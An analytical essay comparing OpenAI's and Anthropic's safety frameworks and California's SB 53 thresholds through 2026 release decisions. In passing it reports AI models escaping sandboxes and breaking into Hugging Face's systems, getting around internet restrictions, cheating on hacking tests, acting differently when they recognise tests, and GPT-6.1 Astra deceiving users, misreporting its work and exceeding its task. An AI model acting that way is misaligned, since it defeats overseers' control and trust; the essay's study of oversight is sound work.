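OpenAI treats uncertainty about a model and uncertainty about how to measure a risk in opposite ways. Doubt about a model can lead to stricter treatment if the risk is already on the tracked list, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, but when OpenAI is deciding whether to list a risk, doubt about how to measure it leads to looser treatment. It makes sense to require measurability for a threshold, since a threshold nobody can test is of little use. But difficulty in measuring a risk is a poor reason to have no fixed duties at all. OpenAI could instead commit to a procedure for unmeasurable risks,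 such as an outside review before each major release.

Persuasion did not meet the other criteria. The first version of the framework tracked it, and its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society has to respond but argued that this does not excuse OpenAI from acting too. In May 2026, OpenAI included the risk again, as harmful manipulation, in the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. As with Google's addition of manipulation, the EU Code's mandatory list probably influenced this change more than the company's own criteria did.

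### If a competitor is less careful

The framework contains a releasing clause based on what other companies do. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that kind of ability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements only if it:

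- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Google's clause on competitors, which does not require an announcement. In the earlier example, five companies each blocked 99 of every 100 attempts at serious misuse until one of them dropped to 90. OpenAI could then drop to 91, but not to 90. Nine attempts in 100 would succeed against its model, compared with one before. If the first company later dropped to 80, OpenAI could drop to 81. The clause keeps OpenAI slightly ahead of its least careful competitor, but sets no fixed minimum.

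The first condition should limit this, but OpenAI decides whether it is met. The public announcement is probably the better check, because customers, governments and journalists could ask questions before safeguards are lowered further.

However, a second provision also lets OpenAI consider competitors, without any of these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect their models. A competitor's weak safeguards might therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards. OpenAI did not cite either provision when it announced in September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

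### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing and safeguards, says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

The company had used three tests: hacking puzzles of professional difficulty, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step operations in simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers passing them necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because none of the tests involves a well-defended target.

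The model's predecessor had fallen short because it did not operate consistently enough. On the web application test, which OpenAI associates with consistency, the new model scored 90 percent and the old one 87 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges, so the difference is about one challenge. OpenAI applied the stricter treatment after this small improvement, which supports its claim that it was being cautious. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

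Five days after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety commitments. The group said that a High cybersecurity rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had tried to clarify this in the system card.

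The disagreement concerns two neighbouring columns of a table. The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column, which lists protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of High cyber models, with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI relied on the risks column, which gives the reason for these protections. It explains that a model with High cyber capability "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" might escape OpenAI's technical controls.

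OpenAI's argument from purpose is reasonable, because a model that cannot act for long without human direction is much less likely to escape on its own. But the framework already provides for such a model. Its appendix on misalignment lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims a developer can use to show that its safeguards are adequate. On the most natural reading, OpenAI still had to address the requirement, and could do so with evidence that the model lacked autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a misalignment report as the potential response for any model rated High or Critical.

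The precautionary rating further weakens OpenAI's position. The company had said it could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from start to finish. It defines long-range autonomy as being able to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, which is nearly the same ability. If uncertainty justified treating the model as High, it is hard to see why similar uncertainty about autonomy justified leaving out a safeguard.

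The Midas Project's case also has a gap, because the requirement applies to large-scale internal deployment and releasing the model to the public did not by itself trigger it. To prove a breach, the group would need to know how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* later presented the case as an example of "evading the rules". The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that OpenAI settled an ambiguity in its own favour in a document published with the product. This can matter legally, because California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

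The disputed safeguard came up again in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment in internal use. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework lists such monitoring among its safeguards against misalignment. The incident shows why leaving the safeguard out was risky, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework in February, because it involved a different model.

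### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still under development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

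Eleven days later, OpenAI said that it had paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and was holding back its largest planned training run. Constantin reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. The monitoring was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports evidence that went well beyond the tests OpenAI had used in February. Astra scored 100 percent on an existing benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control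 of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

In the same post, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. This is not an estimate of the overall risk, because OpenAI has other protections, including automated filters and account monitoring. The release decision therefore relied heavily on the judgment that all the protections together "sufficiently minimize" that risk.

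OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI restricted only the model's most advanced cyber abilities, which were at first available to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws.

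The Critical threshold clearly led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, spend more on monitoring and withhold a valuable feature from most customers. It is less clear whether the company did what its framework required, which was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. After the two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical.

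OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt did not apply while the rating was uncertain, or that it had specified adequate safeguards by the time it resumed. The first answer fits badly with what OpenAI did in February, when "cannot rule out" was enough for it to apply the safeguards for a High rating. The second is hard to check. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High models, and in 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI described the safeguards for Critical models and announced that Astra had met them in the same post.

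The duty to halt thus ends when OpenAI specifies a standard, and OpenAI decides when to do that and how demanding the standard will be. Outsiders can confirm that a standard exists, but they cannot tell whether the company wrote it to match the danger or the safeguards it already had.

OpenAI also chose the tests of whether Astra would stay within its instructions. In one, it gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Later that month, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported simulations in which GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. Both results may be correct, since the situations differed and Astra often appeared to know that the institute's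 tests were simulations. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have been more confident that Astra would stay within its instructions than the full evidence justified.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and tended to continue past the limits of its task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

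None of the framework's three tracked categories concerns whether a model stays within its instructions or reports honestly on its work. The closest is the research category on undermining safeguards, which includes deception but has no level at which OpenAI must withhold a model.

The framework could have indirectly required the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra succeeded a model rated Critical in cybersecurity, so it was probably at least as capable. A model at that level needs safeguards against misalignment, and one way to provide them is to show that the model consistently follows instructions. Under the framework, signs of deception count as evidence that it does not. If the remaining safeguards could not make up for the poor results, OpenAI could not have released the model under its own rules.

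However, OpenAI did not give this explanation in the reported statements. Jain spoke of a trade-off. According to Mint, the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. In November, the company wrote that it held back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed "more time to meet our safety standards", but it did not link the decision to a category or level. On the public evidence, no listed threshold required OpenAI to shelve the model, and the company made the decision on judgment outside the list.

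In this case, OpenAI went further than the text clearly required, at some disadvantage to itself. It made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for that and notes that some users were promising to switch to a competitor. A framework that allowed OpenAI to withhold models only for listed reasons would have been worse, because staff would have had to either release a model they considered unsafe or stretch a category to cover it.

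But Jackson also argues that a private company should not make the decision, given its financial incentives, and that less cautious competitors may not follow its example. The Michael Dukakis Institute makes a similar point about the Critical rating, since OpenAI both wrote the definition and did the assessment. The problem is worse when the limit is unwritten. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions in 4 percent of tests, and OpenAI's unwritten limit was 2 percent. If its next model scores 3 percent and OpenAI releases it, outsiders will not know that the company has relaxed its limit. OpenAI promises in the framework to publish results for major deployments, but this does not clearly require it to publish anything about a model it withheld.

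OpenAI's use of its discretion also changed over the year. In February, before any serious incident had become public, it read an ambiguous safeguard narrowly and released the model. After the Hugging Face break-in, it repeatedly chose the more cautious option. In late September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. These decisions are consistent with the company having learned from its mistakes, but also with it being careful when people are watching. The framework would not prevent OpenAI from returning to narrow readings once attention moved elsewhere.

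OpenAI could remove some of this doubt by publishing how it tests whether a model stays within its instructions, what result it requires, and how GPT-6.1 Astra scored. Developers might then train models to pass that test, so the company would have to keep some of the test material secret and replace it regularly. It would also need to remain free to withhold a model that passed but still seemed dangerous.

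OpenAI's leaders have since proposed thresholds that would apply across the industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each shared capability threshold. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Shared thresholds would make it harder for one company to change its own thresholds unnoticed. Like any single number, though, perplexity could miss important differences between models. A model that behaves like GPT-6.1 Astra could predict text as well as one that stays within its instructions.

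## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a few months before OpenAI's framework. In the early versions, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model with certain dangerous abilities until it had matching safeguards. Since February 2026, it has kept its existing protections, but for more dangerous models it mainly promises to publish its reasoning. The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

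### Numbers and a promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model could reach ASL-3 under a bright-line rule if it succeeded at 50 percent of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. It could also reach ASL-3 under a standard if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of someone deliberately causing catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks.

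Anthropic also used numerical thresholds to decide when to test its models. It would test for ASL-3 abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. If the danger began at 600 units, the tests would give a warning at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger a warning, and Anthropic could train it up to 396 units before testing again, which is still well below 600. If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

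Two clauses in the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions. If a test proved too cautious, Anthropic could replace it, but had to amend the policy before resuming training. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development threatening imminent catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions after consulting governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. However, Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

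### From fixed tests to written arguments

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict. It also extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. Reaching the self-replication threshold would now lead to further testing rather than automatically to stronger safeguards.

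At the same time, Anthropic published a review of the policy's first year, in which it admitted several failures to follow the letter of the policy. It had completed one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. The three-day delay was trivial, but it was easy to identify only because the policy set a numerical deadline, and a weak argument for a model's safety is harder to recognise as a breach.

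By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had four capability thresholds. "ASL" now meant a set of safeguards rather than a type of model.

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improves the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 expected |
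| AI R&D-4 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerates AI progress | At least ASL-4 security; a written case expected |

Anthropic had not yet said in detail what ASL-4 safeguards would involve. In 2023, it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it dropped a version of that commitment in March 2025 because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for treating a model as ASL-3 without a public definition of the next level. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic had changed the text openly, so it did not breach the policy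 then in force, but it had removed the promise about two months before it would have had to keep it.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that each notably more capable model was still below the threshold. The company had to identify the main threats, test whether the model lacked the skills to carry them out, try hard to draw those skills out, and forecast how further work might improve the results. If it could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. This worked like a rebuttable presumption, except that Anthropic also judged its own rebuttal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision.

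Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Its announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, said the company had not determined whether the model had passed the ASL-3 threshold. But Opus 4 knew more about weapons than earlier models, and "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks" was no longer possible. The company did rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards for Opus 4 and for ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4.

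The policy required Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 safeguards once it could not rule out the risk, as Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* acknowledged, although the company's description of the decision as "precautionary and provisional" makes it sound voluntary. Anthropic could decide how much evidence was enough to rule out the risk. It had also chosen to start work on the safeguards early, although its previous model did not need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

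ASL-3 safeguards included layered defences against misuse and security meant to stop most attackers, including terrorists and organised criminals, from stealing the model. Anthropic expected the security work to take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the security standard by excluding theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. Previously, the only insiders excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get around the safeguards by jailbreaking the model than by stealing it. This argument is reasonable, but the narrower standard took effect only eight days before the release, when Anthropic had to meet it.

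### What "cannot rule out" does to a threshold

Whether a model needs stricter safeguards can depend on how much doubt the company accepts about whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a company believes there is a 20 percent chance that a model gives novices significant help with a weapon. The model would need stricter safeguards if they apply whenever the chance is at least 5 percent, but not if they apply only when the model has more likely than not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy never gave a figure for how much doubt is acceptable, and neither did OpenAI when it used similar reasoning for its precautionary High and Critical treatment of cyber abilities.

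A "cannot rule out" test favours caution, but it can stop the threshold from distinguishing between models. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The uncertain evidence was enough for Anthropic to apply safeguards to its own models, but Anthropic thought it was too weak to persuade governments and competitors to act.

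Caution is also easier when the required safeguards are easy to meet. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report meets much of what the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required, and Anthropic already had ASL-3 safeguards, so a more cautious finding would probably have added few requirements. By contrast, if Anthropic had been unable to rule out CBRN-4, it would probably have needed ASL-4 safeguards that it had not defined and might not have been able to build.

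### Removing the pledge to pause

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard, it could temporarily use other measures that gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, it had to withdraw the model or, if it could not secure the weights, delete them. It also had to pause training equally capable models until it met the security standard.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed this general pledge. It separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations still require a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

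Anthropic argued that a careful developer that paused alone might let less careful ones set the pace, and would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that government action on AI safety had been slow and that a company could not provide some of the highest safeguards on its own. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

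Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances, but only for a "highly capable" model, defined mainly by its ability to speed up AI research. The result depends on its competitors:

| Competitors with, or close to, a highly capable model | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clearly none | Yes, until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or loses its lead |
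| All have strong safety measures | Yes, until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| At least one lacks strong safety measures | No |
| Anthropic does not have enough information | It uses its best judgment |

The commitment therefore lapses when a competitor is careless, which is when the overall risk is likely to be highest. The delay commitments also don't cover a model that helps people build weapons but isn't highly capable in this sense. Anthropic promises to keep protections for such models at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones, but it has in effect dropped its promise to stop if it could not build the next safeguards.

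In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that if the commitment had always depended on competitors, the policy could have said so. The 2023 text supports this criticism, since Anthropic explicitly refused in a footnote to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse.

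Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and its argument about pausing alone is plausible. But any developer can make that argument, which leads to the same gradual weakening as in the earlier example of five companies lowering their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careless developers overtake one that has paused, had not yet happened. It could have kept the duty to pause with an exception for that situation, much like the 2023 emergency clause.

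Version 3.0 contains part of such a procedure. If Anthropic proceeds largely because competitors' models would pose the risk anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve the report explaining its reasoning. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high, that report must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the exception harder to use without notice, but they do not limit how much risk the company may accept.

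### Cyber operations and Claude Mythos Preview

As models became better at hacking, Anthropic weakened the policy's requirements on cyber abilities.

| Version | Treatment of cyber abilities | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Part of the general ASL-3 standard for catastrophic misuse | Withhold an ASL-3 model until experts tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it; vetted users could have access earlier |
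| 2.2 (2025) | On a separate list of abilities that needed investigation | Consult experts, test before or after release, document notable results and consider restricting access |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | No threshold or separate entry | Nothing specific |

In version 2.2, cyber operations were the only entry on the separate list. Anthropic said it could not yet define a threshold and that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. Like OpenAI's research categories, the list committed the company to studying a danger but did not specify when it had to act. Anthropic left persuasion off the list because it considered the risk too poorly understood.

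In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners because of its cyber abilities. The policy's wording did not require this, since none of its thresholds covered cyber attacks and its commitments to delay depended on a model's ability to automate AI research. The restriction was consistent with version 3.1 of the policy, which had taken effect on 2 April and clarified that Anthropic remained free to take measures such as pausing development whenever it thought them appropriate.

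Earlier versions of the policy would have treated the decision differently. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to consider restricting access, but not to do it. Under version 1.0, if Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview substantially increased the risk of a catastrophic cyber attack, it could not have released the model generally until it passed expert testing. Version 1.0 specifically included the option of limiting access to vetted users, so it might have required the measure Anthropic chose in 2026.

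OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was also stricter than its framework clearly required. Both cases suggest that companies don't always use their discretion to avoid caution. But the Responsible Scaling Policy also sets no conditions for ending the restriction on Mythos Preview. If Anthropic made the model generally available, the policy might require a new analysis of weapons, misalignment and automated research, but would not specifically require one of cyber attacks. OpenAI's framework at least required OpenAI to claim that Astra's safeguards met a stated standard, and outsiders could then question that claim.

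Anthropic can still have duties on cyber risk even though its policy sets no cyber threshold. It deals with legal requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and cyber offence is one of the four risks that the EU Code requires signatories to assess.

### The chemical and biological thresholds

Version 3.0 replaced the old weapons thresholds with two that cover chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear or radiological ones. Anthropic's reports on individual models, including its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, call them CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known types of weapon and closely follows CBRN-3. A model reaches CB-1 by significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

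Anthropic rewrote CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, in May 2026. Under the February wording, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, requires that the model be able to replace scarce human expertise. It must enable a well-resourced team to design and use a weapon for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

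The change makes the threshold easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Suppose a model halves the time a team needs to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a leading specialist. That model would probably have met the February definition, but it doesn't meet the current one. A model that replaces the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 meets the current definition but not the earlier one. In its published summary of the changes, Anthropic says only that the new wording tracks the threat better.

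To apply either definition, Anthropic has to predict what a team could achieve with the model, which it can't observe directly. Version 2.2 of the policy treated a threshold as crossed unless Anthropic could show otherwise, while version 3.4 requires Anthropic to discuss in its reports whether it believes a model has crossed one. Anthropic can still choose to treat a model as above the threshold when it is unsure, but the policy no longer has a general rule requiring this.

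A CB-2 finding also has milder consequences than a CBRN-4 finding would have had. Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying ways to build such a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends stronger security for the industry, which would probably have to withstand well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to meet that standard itself. The threshold therefore guarantees less protection, but Anthropic may also be more honest about whether a model has crossed it, since a company that would have to stop work after a crossing has a strong reason to conclude that none has occurred.

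### Reports and reviewers in place of a trigger

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's publicly released models and some that the company uses only internally. It describes the threats, test results and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, so a report can cover dangers that have no threshold.

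The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the report and any plans that depend on it. They also made the main decisions under version 2.2, so the old trigger was never fully outside the company's control. But if they concluded that the safeguards were inadequate, version 2.2 required Anthropic to restrict the model and its further development. They can now conclude that the risk is high and still proceed, as long as they explain why the benefits justify it.

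Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap for improving its safeguards, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. By April 2026, it had met two of these goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can easily check that a company has launched a project, but the launch is weak evidence that the project will make its models more secure.

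An outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to assess Anthropic's conclusions. In February, Anthropic said that none of its current models required a review, although it was running trials. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time, and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see nearly the whole report and can publish their criticisms.

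The reviewers cannot block a release, however, and their opinion may not arrive until after Anthropic has decided to go ahead. The company sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to have reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider a report, but does not yet require this. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures but does not assess whether its decisions were sound.

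Compulsory review also depends on a threshold that Anthropic has revised twice. In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI abilities rather than researchers' productivity. If ordinary progress equals a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) each year. Under version 3.4, models also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

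Anthropic decided in version 3.4 that a model would not meet the acceleration test if it merely kept progress steady. For example, if other factors halved the rate of progress and AI tools doubled it again, the test would not be met because the overall rate would be unchanged, even though the tools had a very large effect. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of runaway acceleration, which it admits has been difficult to define. A threshold with numbers can therefore still depend heavily on the company's interpretation.

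Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It publishes each change and the board must approve it, but a numerical trigger constrains a company less than it appears to if the company can redefine it within weeks. The reporting requirements are easier to enforce in some respects, because anyone can see whether more than six months have passed since the last report, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted text and can report suspected breaches. These checks make it harder for Anthropic to hide a risk or contradict itself, but they cannot make it stop when safeguards are not ready, which the earlier policy required.

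## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic first published their safety frameworks as voluntary promises. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so since 1 January 2026 a developer that breaks its own framework may be breaking state law. New York and Illinois passed similar laws after California did. All three states use the same numerical thresholds, and none lets an official extend the law to a developer that falls below them.

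### Who SB 53 applies to

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training that the developer applies to an existing model. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's threshold but reaches only 38 percent of California's.

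Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

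A developer can therefore avoid the main duties by staying below either threshold. If a company with $2 billion in revenue trains its largest model with 9 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 does not apply to it at all. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations has only the basic duties. The US chip limits of 2022 had the same weakness, since Nvidia could avoid them by getting below just one of two thresholds. Counting affiliates' revenue at least stops a company from avoiding the law by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

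California has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. In the law's findings, the legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer in the state's frontier AI law. The department must consider whether developers can tell early and easily that the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A new numerical threshold would meet these criteria better than a judgment-based clause. The legislature would then have to pass a new law to make any change, which could take many months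 while developers continue to release models.

SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. That might help them interpret unclear terms such as "material modification", but a court could hardly read "greater than 10^26" to include 9 × 10^25. The whistleblower protections cover safety staff who report catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold, but the company must already be a frontier developer.

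### Expert advice on thresholds

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the 2025 California report. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to choose a threshold that matches their aim. They distinguished thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of training, the model's abilities, and the model's effect on society. A law meant to protect start-ups might reasonably exempt small businesses, whereas one meant to prevent misuse should base its threshold on dangerous abilities.

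They also asked when someone can first measure the quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can measure compute early, test results later, and the number of users later still. If a developer learns only after release that a law applies to its model, it is too late to require care in choosing the training data.

Even so, the report concluded that lawmakers should not rely solely on cost-based thresholds such as training compute. Models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms quickly outdate any fixed threshold. Compute is also a poor guide to how people will use a model. Like Heim and Koessler, the report therefore suggested using compute, if at all, only as a first filter. It cited the EU AI Act's alternative criteria and scientific panel as an example of flexibility.

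SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It adds a revenue threshold to the compute threshold, but this narrows the group of developers with the main duties and can't bring in a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against customary measures of company size, because a small company can build an influential and risky model. Revenue is still a sensible way to spare start-ups the cost of compliance, which was one of the legislature's stated aims. But SB 53 uses compute as more than a first filter, because no official can examine a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and decide that the law should apply.

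In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) raised a related concern about relying on a single threshold. They proposed independent audits for general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best, but acknowledged problems with this definition. For example, if progress slows, few systems will beat the previous year's best, so few will need audits. The definition could also miss a system trained on specialised data that is dangerous in one field but does poorly on general tests.

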